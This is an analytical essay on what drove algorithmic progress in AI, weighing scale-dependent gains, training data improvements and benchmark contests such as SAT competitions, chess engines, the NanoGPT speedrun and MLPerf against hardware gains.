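$$86.2\,C_T^{-0.093} = 39.7\,C_L^{-0.067} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.39}$$

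The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the fitted results, the advantage grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, the curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold.

Most of the other changes had little effect on the exponent. It was 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for the modern one, and changing the optimizer also made little difference.

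Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, using calculation rather than experiment. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law under which most extra compute should go to larger models. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with its Chinchilla scaling law, under which model size and the amount of training text should grow together. The earlier mistake wasted little compute in small models, but the waste grew with model size.

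### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a large training run in 2023 used about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At that scale, their curves imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction. Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale add a 2.6-fold gain, and together the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

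This suggests that much of the measured progress in methods came from adopting the transformer rather than from a steady flow of inventions. The transformer's advantage kept growing because researchers kept buying more compute.

The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain, though. The fits start at $10^{16}$ FLOP, and according to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$. The 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times that limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still pass through the measured results at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

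The estimated total has changed between versions of the study. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share due to scale-dependent changes has varied much less. It was close to 90% in that version and 91% in the first, which MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, summarised for a larger budget. The total is best read as a rough order of magnitude, but the conclusion that scale-dependent changes dominate seems more robust.

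Scale dependence also means that there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, since the rate varies with the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token activates only part of the network. The models share the same design, but each is trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm doesn't change, because compute grows about fourfold a year. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

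These results partly support the compute explanation, since growing budgets may account for some of the progress that regressions attribute to better methods. But they don't support its strong form. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, companies would have needed hundreds of times more compute to get the same result with LSTMs, so companies depended on the invention of the transformer.

Benchmarks could have helped people recognise the transformer's advantage. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the transformer needed a ninth of the compute to match Google's earlier translation system on WMT-14, a shared translation benchmark, only a year after that system appeared. The advantage was already visible at a scale that researchers could afford. Benchmark results at that scale would not have revealed a method that helped only in much larger models.

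### Byrnes's critique of the standard estimates

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that three well-known estimates describe different things and agree only by coincidence. They are the eight-month halving time from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of a fourfold yearly gain by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

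He thinks the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of scale dependence. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, the usual calculation would still have shown years of algorithmic progress as compute budgets grew. He attributes most of the fall in running costs reported in *The Price of Progress* to distillation, in which a small, cheap model learns from the outputs of a large one.

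Amodei's guess would amount to a 16,000-fold gain if it held for seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck and the share falls to 40%. Engineers then raise it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider would already have counted the new chips' full capacity as extra compute.

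Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8.

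Byrnes chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. The example shows that his account is possible, but many other breakdowns would also fit. He acknowledges this, and also that he has no experience training language models.

A reader's reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. One they left out, a new optimizer called Muon, may give about a twofold gain by itself. A coauthor answered that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023, before many of those innovations appeared. That is a fair defence of the study, but it leaves Byrnes with little experimental evidence about the years since.

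The reply also describes three families of language models tested on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two openly released families from 2023 to reach the same score. The reader attributes this to better methods. Byrnes replies that Gopher was trained on about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the other two. Because both the data and the methods differ, the comparison can't show which of them reduced the compute needed.

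### The argument for data progress

Byrnes took his emphasis on data from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that better training data accounts for most of the progress that compute doesn't explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test.

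Millidge argues that good data is data that suits the tasks developers care about or, "cynically: the evals". Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who wanders in from the jungle to sit an exam, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have prepared them for it since birth. The jungle child may well be better at jungle skills, and Llama 2 may know more about obscure internet forums, but exams and benchmarks don't measure these things.

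If this is right, benchmarks shape progress through the data that companies make or buy. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, apparently mostly from large AI laboratories. But spending alone does not show whether the laboratories are aiming at the benchmarks themselves or at the tasks their customers pay for, with benchmarks as a convenient summary.

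In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho largely accepts the argument and adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale cannot easily explain this, whereas better data can. Ho also cites distillation as a way for data to save compute. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of the training compute, though that figure excludes the compute needed to train BERT first. Ho is not sure that this explanation fits the measured rates of progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

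Gundlach and colleagues could not test the argument because they trained every model on the same collection of web text. They measured loss, which depends on the text a model has to predict, so models trained on different datasets are hard to compare. Millidge presented no detailed evidence but proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

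### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran much the same experiment with openly available methods and data. They chose one training recipe and one text collection, or corpus, to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

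They trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and maximum text length. They repeated each run on the main curves with at least three random starting points, because small models' test scores are noisy.

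The models' scores came from OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han used these scores to calculate the compute-equivalent gains of newer corpora and recipes over older ones.

At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain, while changing recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. This is the most direct evidence so far for Millidge's prediction. It also suggests that much of the progress earlier studies attributed to better algorithms could have come from better data.

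Tuning is a possible weakness. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, but could not try every combination of settings. For OLMo-2, they used rates that Ai2 had already worked out for small models. If this gave OLMo-2 an advantage, the true gain from recipes would be even smaller. But other settings could favour either older or newer recipes, and they say the uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars indicate.

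More importantly, the result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Without stable training and efficient use of memory, a run across thousands of processors may fail or become impractically slow. This benefit barely appears in small experiments. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and run out of the best text sooner.

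*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, supports the point about filtering. It compared data selection methods by training more than 500 models with $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. The best strategy was to keep the top 3% of the data at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but the top 30% for a model with $10^{23}$ FLOP. The researchers' own selection method kept a clear advantage over strong alternatives at every scale they tested, which suggests that selection still matters for large models, even though they need a different selection of data.

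Patel and Han also left out artificial text, data written by experts, and everything after pretraining, such as training models to reason. Much of the recent progress comes from those later stages, so their result applies mainly to the period when pretraining was the main source of gains.

### Whether data and recipes are independent

The measured compute savings from data and recipes combined are much smaller than the product of their separate savings. Independent savings would multiply, so this result conflicts with Patel and Han's description of the gains as mostly independent.

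| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New data | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| New recipe | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Product of the two | 1.87-fold | about 44-fold |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

The measured gain is only a third of the product. Random error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even the upper end of the reported range for the joint gain, 1.65-fold a year, would reach only about 20-fold in six years. The shortfall resembles the one in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, where the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

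The claim of independence comes from a different calculation. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and fitted

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{recipe effect} + \text{data effect}$$

This accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipes and data. The researchers trained only one model per combination, so they cannot separate the two. The newest recipe with the newest data is only one of the 49 combinations, so the fit could be good overall but poor for that one.

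Adding up scores is also different from multiplying compute savings. Suppose the newest combination leads the oldest by 10 points at the same compute. If each tenfold cut in compute lowers its score by 10 points, it can match the old score with a tenth of the compute. If each cut lowers its score by only 5 points, it can match the old score with a hundredth. The same lead therefore gives different compute-equivalent gains, depending on how steeply the score rises with compute. The effects on scores could be nearly additive even though the savings overlap.

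The overlap weakens the claim that the two gains are independent, but data still contributed more than the recipe in these small models. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 starting point, changing the data first gives a 12-fold gain, which the new recipe multiplies by only about 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, which the new data multiplies by about 4. When the two orders are averaged on a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 72% of the joint gain, compared with 66% if the separate gains simply multiplied.

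The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is also well below the standard estimate of about threefold a year. Patel and Han attribute the difference to their small models and to improvements they did not test. The standard estimate could also be too high, as Whitfill and Byrnes argue for different reasons.

### How the choice of test shapes the result

Models trained on the Pile, one of the newer corpora, scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. OLMES mostly asks questions in ordinary English, so a small model that spends part of its training on patents learns less that helps it on the test. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the order. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem solving would have given very different numbers.

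The ranking of recipes can change with the test too. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored worse on OLMES than the older GPT-2 recipe but was better at predicting held-out text from an educational web collection. Patel and Han suspect noise in the test scores. With results this noisy, the gain for any single year is much less reliable than the trend over the whole period.

The newer corpora have a further advantage because their filters were often chosen by testing. UltraFineWeb trained a program to predict which text would improve a model's measured performance. The DataComp-LM contest produced DCLM-Baseline, a filtered corpus, by trying different examples of "good" text and comparing the resulting benchmark scores. If these tests resemble OLMES, some of the 12-fold gain from data reflects a closer match between the training text and OLMES.

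Researchers at Apple explicitly selected training data for its similarity to benchmark questions. They took questions from ten standard benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and used a language model to measure how similar each document was to each question. They then trained a fast classifier to recognise documents like those that ranked highest, and used it to select the top tenth of the whole collection. To avoid training on the test questions, they used only the benchmarks' training questions, where these existed, and removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

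To reach the same scores, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute as models trained on this selection, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. This experiment comes closer than the other retraining experiments to changing a benchmark and observing the effect. The available web text was the same, and the scores used to select from it changed what the models could do. The researchers write that benchmarks implicitly guide progress as well as measure it.

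The comparison with unfiltered text does not show how much benchmarks contributed, because developers without them would still have filtered out junk. They could have relied on their own judgement or on how well models predicted a trusted set of documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that the second method would have led to different choices. It examines a common filter that keeps web pages resembling a small high-quality collection. The filter reliably improves benchmark scores but does not necessarily make a model better at predicting that collection. A developer who judged the filter only by prediction might have rejected it.

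The choice of benchmarks partly determines whether selecting data by benchmark produces generally better models. When the Apple researchers selected data for the ten standard tests, the models did best on those tests but lost some of their broader abilities. When they selected data using 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the usual alternatives on the ten standard tests. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to tasks not used in the selection, although how much cannot be measured from multiple-choice scores alone.

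## Contests in which hardware can be held fixed

Retraining experiments show which inputs improved a model, but not how much a contest had to do with them. It is easier to work out the most that a contest could have contributed. In several fields, people have competed on shared test problems for decades, and some of their old programs still run. When an old and a new program run on the same computer, faster hardware cannot explain the difference in their results. The difference comes from better software, including any improvements the contest caused, so it is an upper limit on what the contest did for methods, at least on the problems tested. This limit leaves out any effect on hardware, such as good results persuading someone to buy a faster machine.

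### Solvers for planning problems

Airlines and power companies make many of their plans with software called solvers. A linear program is the problem of finding the quantities that minimise a cost while satisfying a list of constraints, where the cost and constraints are all weighted sums. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities, such as the number of planes, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Developers have shared a library of mixed-integer problems, MIPLIB, since 1992. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, credits the library with greatly helping the development of solvers and reports that developers now routinely test every new method on it.

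In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Thorsten Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran the leading solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran one old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern computer. The last column of the table gives algorithms' share of the combined speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale.

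| | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold | 57% |

Even if shared tests caused all of the improvement in algorithms, they would account for only about half of the progress on these problems. Many of the same companies develop the kinds of solver in both rows, and both kinds have public test problems, yet one improved over five times as much as the other. A shared test evidently does not determine how much progress a field makes. Koch and colleagues report little theoretical progress on linear programs, so developers of linear solvers may have had fewer good ideas left to find.

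These averages cover only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. On the modern computer, 149 of the 240 problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB were beyond every old solver, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. Including such problems makes the speed-up almost arbitrary. If a failed run counts as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. The upper bound on the contest's contribution is therefore much less precise than "50-fold" suggests.

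Koch and colleagues also warn that the measured gain may exceed the gain on customers' own problems, because developers tuned their solvers heavily on MIPLIB problems as competition on benchmarks became fiercer.

It is hard to say how much of the 50-fold gain depended on a shared library, because there is no comparison group of solver developers who worked without public benchmarks. Hernandez and Brown report that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a fixed machine, and note that the field had long been commercially valuable. Companies that sell solvers have customers who will pay for speed and whose problems they can use as private tests.

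Estimates of the hardware gain vary even more than estimates of the software gain. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up in solver software between 1991 and 2015, and a hardware speed-up of about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015. The hardware figure is an estimate of overall hardware speed. The much smaller 20-fold figure from Koch and colleagues is more useful here because it measures how much faster one solver ran on a newer desktop computer.

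The effects of hardware and software have also become harder to separate. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that graphics processors have since begun to speed up linear programming. An algorithm redesigned for these chips looks like a software gain on a computer that has them, but may be useless on a computer without them.

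### Swapping solvers and computers in SAT

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Researchers held the first SAT competition in 1992 and have run a regular series since 2002. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. They allowed 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved.

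| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Best of the old solvers on each problem | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Best of the new solvers on each problem | 124 | 198 |

With the best solver chosen for each problem, new software on the old computer solved exactly as many SAT problems as old software on the new computer. Either change alone added 37 solved problems and the two together added 111, so each added twice as many once the other had been made. In the AlexNet computer vision example, by contrast, better methods and more compute overlapped, so each added less once the other had changed.

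As a result, the upper limit on the competitions' contribution depends on the computer. Better software accounted for at most 37 more problems on the 1999 machine and 74 on the 2019 machine. Most of the gain required both better software and the newer machine. Averaging the two figures would hide this by dividing the credit equally.

MapleSat19 won the main SAT contest of 2019 and solved the most problems on the new computer, but it came last among the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed. If they are right, the contest rewarded programs that suited the computers of its time, much like the "hardware lottery" Hooker describes.

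A set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth shows how much of the software gain could come from a single idea. Knuth wrote them to represent different periods of research, in a uniform style and without special hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, the best solver representing the period before the late 1990s solved 45 problems. The version with conflict-driven clause learning, in which a solver records why an attempt failed so that it does not repeat the mistake, solved 104. On the 1999 computer, the two solved 15 and 31. The solver Grasp used this kind of learning in 1996, after the first competition but well before the regular series, so the later contests did not produce the idea, though they may have helped to refine and spread it.

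The choice of problems probably favours the new solvers somewhat. Fichte and colleagues used a set drawn largely from the 2009 and 2012 competitions, which other researchers had often used for tuning. They chose it because older problems were too easy for modern solvers and many newer ones were too large for the 1999 computer.

### Chess engines

Chess programs compete in tournaments and on public rating lists, and Sutton used their history as evidence for the importance of computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Adamczewski (2022) tested engines at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to historical progress. In *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, VandeWettering (2014) reports a similar result from an older test of the program Crafty by its developer, Bob Hyatt. On the same machine, a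 version from about 2010 was 360 Elo points stronger than the 1995 version, while faster hardware would have added about 800 points over those years.

Software seems to have mattered more since then. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one, while affordable processors had become only 8 times faster, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. In *Software vs hardware*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, Jouni (2022) relays a rougher estimate from Vondele, a participant in Stockfish's online chat, of a 400-fold gain from software and a 10-fold gain from hardware since about 2010. The Stockfish test used only fast games and the forum figures are informal, so the shift towards software is more credible than the exact numbers.

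Stockfish is also an example of how a test can exaggerate progress. Its developers test new versions against old ones, and in those matches the 2021 version led the 2013 version by 631 Elo points. That lead was about two thirds larger than the 379 points between the same versions on a rating list that included many other engines.

As in SAT, the size of the software gain can depend on the computer. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the old computer, and the new engine gets just enough computing power to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on the new computer, and the old engine gets just enough computing power to compete with it. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power, which is a 100-fold software gain, and the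 old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power, which is a 10,000-fold gain. Much of the difference between the two gains could come from adapting engines to bigger computers.

Even a match on equal hardware does not hold fixed the compute used to develop the engines. In a debate between bob and syzygy in the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, one of them points out that faster computers let programmers tune their engines in extremely short games. Those improvements would also help on a 20-year-old computer, so a test that runs new engines on old hardware would count them as software progress, although programmers needed modern hardware to find them. The gain on fixed hardware remains an upper limit on what competition contributed, but some of it is due to compute.

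*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) studied SAT, chess and four other areas, and found that gains from algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Software therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the total. The newer comparisons put software's share somewhat higher for mixed-integer programs and recent chess engines. Shared tests could have caused much of the progress in these fields by leading to better methods, but probably not nearly all of it.

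### The NanoGPT speedrun

Some machine learning contests now fix the hardware from the start, so nobody needs to find an old computer. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, the same loss as Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants may change almost anything except the text and its order, but must repeat their runs often enough to show that they did not reach the target by luck. Each record comes with public code, so the next entrant can start from it.

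| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's original version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and rotary position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimizer, Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Longer passages of text and a faster way to process them |
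| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many more small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | An entry by the company Recursive |

Wang (2026) reports the June record of 77.34 seconds, which brings the total speed-up to about 35-fold. Much of the early gain came from learning more from each token. By early 2025, the record time had fallen 15-fold, and the number of tokens used had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion in the original run to 0.73 billion.

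Most of the speed-up came from existing ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas that entrants had substantially adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about 14% of the total speed-up, and Muon alone for about half of that. These figures depend on one researcher's judgement, aided by an AI model, of where each idea came from.

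The starting point was also out of date. It was based on a 2019 model, so entrants could draw on years of published improvements. METR observes that the first 20 records mostly caught up with existing research, and that a third of the later ones contained new ideas. The record time fell about 6.5-fold a year until March 2026. Two analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach, cited by METR, found that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-2 has fallen only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. The speedrun therefore seems to have applied several years of other people's progress in a few months, so its speed-up greatly overstates how fast a contest generates new methods.

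The contest still mattered, because entrants had to find out which published ideas worked together, and they shared the answer as working code. Even that contribution is hard to measure, because many of the imported ideas had probably already worked on other benchmarks. Jordan says, for example, that many of Muon's details came from experiments in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, while a key mathematical step came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse.

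AI agents have recently joined the speedrun, and their difficulties suggest that sharing records helps. In experiments by the company Prime Intellect, agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed access to new human records to keep improving. Similarly, METR found that the four records credited partly to agents by April 2026 all used imported or adapted ideas. But four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people, and Wang's description of the June record as "AI-for-AI work" suggests that agents are still improving.

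### Whether small gains carry over

A method that speeds up the training of a small model may do little for a large one. Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't scale, but cites one test from October 2024, in which a version enlarged to 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. At the time, the small model trained about 3.5 times faster than the original, so a good part of the gain carried over to a model 12 times as large, although the two comparisons use different measures of performance.

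Muon has been used much more widely. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large language models, adopted it. This is the best evidence that the speedrun can produce methods that are useful elsewhere. But METR also notes that the record includes only ideas that worked, so nobody knows how many failed attempts each success required or how many methods that are useful at large scale the contest would reject.

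In Karpathy's newer contest, entrants train a model to beat GPT-2 on a set of tests. The documentation for nanochat (2026) requires each change to work for models of different sizes, which should exclude changes that help at only one size. The contest still cannot identify methods that help only at scales the entrants cannot afford.

### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf lets entrants change far less. They submit only a training algorithm, chiefly the optimizer, and the organisers fix the models, data and hardware. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a target on each of several tasks, such as recognising images and translating text. In one division, entrants supply a single range of settings to try on every task. In the other, the algorithm must choose its own settings. The first contest drew 18 entries from 10 teams, according to *Accelerating neural network training*, an analysis of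 the results.

The gains were small. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the contest, reports that the winner of the first division, Distributed Shampoo, trained models 28% faster than the baseline. In the other division, only Schedule Free AdamW beat the baseline, by 8%. Unlike the speedrun, AlgoPerf started from a strong, carefully tuned method, and entrants could not gain by redesigning the model or fitting their algorithm to a single task. Its results are therefore probably a better guide than the speedrun's to how much a contest improves on the best current training algorithms, although only ten teams entered and a larger contest might produce different results.

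The winning idea was again older than the contest, since other researchers had published the original Shampoo optimizer in 2018. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, and the method by Bernstein and Newhouse that Jordan used was originally a way to speed Shampoo up. Selection worked here as its defenders describe. Two contests with very different rules favoured the same family of optimizers, so it is less likely that either result was peculiar to one test.

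Shampoo's win left open how useful it is in practice. *DASH* (Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues) reports that Shampoo's heavy internal calculations still slow training significantly, and proposes a faster implementation. AlgoPerf measured total training time, so Shampoo's 28% gain already accounts for this slowdown. A faster implementation could increase the gain without any new idea about how networks should learn.

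### DataComp and DataComp-LM

DataComp, which began in 2023, fixes the training recipe and lets entrants compete on data. The organisers supply 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Entrants choose which to keep, train a standard model to match images with captions, and test it on 38 tasks. At a given scale, everyone uses the same model and the same compute, so a better score must come from better data or random variation.

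The best-known selection, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion image-caption pairs. A model trained on it classified 79.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. An OpenAI model with the same design and training compute scored 75.5%. But one of the filters behind DataComp-1B kept images similar to those in ImageNet's training set, so some of the 3.7-point gain may come from the training data's closer match to the test.

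DataComp-LM, from 2024, applies the same design to language models. It provides 240 trillion tokens of web text, fixed recipes for several model sizes, and 53 tests. Its organisers' own selection from that text is DCLM-Baseline, which the Apple researchers later used for comparison. Their results imply that models trained on unfiltered text needed about 2.2 times as much compute as models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

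That saving is large by AlgoPerf's standards, but the organisers made both DataComp-1B and DCLM-Baseline themselves, as starting points for other entrants. The results show the value of testing many datasets under equal conditions, but not what competition between teams added, because one well-funded group could have run the same tests privately.

### MLPerf

MLPerf Training differs from these contests because entrants bring their own hardware. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes it as a measure of how fast systems can train models to a target quality. Record times have fallen quickly, but the number and type of chips often change along with the software. The next table compares the best times NVIDIA reported from the November 2025 and June 2026 rounds (NVIDIA, 2025, 2026). Total chip time is the training time multiplied by the number of chips.

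| Task | November 2025 | June 2026 | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, full benchmark run | 10 min, 5,120 chips | 7.07 min, 8,192 chips | 51,200 → 57,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full benchmark run | 5.2 min, 512 chips | 4.46 min, 1,024 chips | 2,660 → 4,570 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 0.40 min, 512 chips | 0.4 min, 512 chips | 205 → 205 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 12.5 min, 1,152 chips | 17.1 min, 512 chips | 14,400 → 8,760 |

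For the largest model, the time fell by 29%, but the number of chips rose by 60%. Total chip time therefore rose, so the record came from using more hardware. The software may still have improved, because coordinating more chips takes extra work that better software can partly offset. For FLUX.1, total chip time fell by 39%, but the later entry used newer chips and a smaller cluster, which is easier to run efficiently.

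Only the fine-tuning task used the same number and generation of chips in both rounds, and its time did not change at the precision reported. A single task over seven months is weak evidence about software progress in general. The effect of newer chips is easier to see. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) reports that its GB300 systems trained models up to 1.6 times faster than its GB200 systems with the same number of chips. That is the manufacturer's best case, and the newer systems may also have had better-tuned software.

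Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the tasks change. MLCommons (2026) added two benchmarks in the June round to keep up with the kinds of models companies now train. Cleanly separating the gains due to hardware from those due to software would require running old and new software on both old and new chips, as Fichte and colleagues did for SAT.

MLPerf could also have contributed to progress in hardware. Nvidia advertises its results, and rival chipmakers have a reason to design systems that do well on the same tasks. If the contest led any chipmaker to build faster systems, a comparison on fixed hardware would not count that contribution.

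## Whether leaderboard gains survive retesting on equal terms

Shared benchmarks could have helped researchers choose better methods only if the winning methods really were better. A leaderboard seldom shows this, because the winning method may also have used a newer network, more carefully tuned settings or training data closer to the test. Some researchers have therefore retested published methods under the same conditions.

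### Old methods with equal tuning

In 2017 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested several designs for predicting text, a task on which new designs had repeatedly set records. The earlier comparisons had used different code and limited computing power. Melis and colleagues gave each design the same kind of large automated search for good settings. The standard LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, then outperformed the newer designs and set new records on two shared collections of text, the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

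Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search by similarity. Researchers had reported great advances over four years, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. But one widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50 for its own method and the weaker GoogLeNet for the competing methods. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs and GoogLeNet scored 41.1%. Another team's code contained an adjustment worth 2 points that its paper did not mention. Most teams also checked their accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best result.

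Musgrave and colleagues retested the methods with the same network, optimizer and image preparation. They tuned each method's settings on held-out training data, not the test set. Most methods performed about equally well, and the researchers call the true improvement over time "marginal at best". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even contrastive loss, the simple method that the later ones built on, did about as well as the others.

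Image search had still improved. A team that replaced GoogLeNet with ResNet-50 got a better system, but the improvement came from a network developed for ImageNet rather than from the team's new method.

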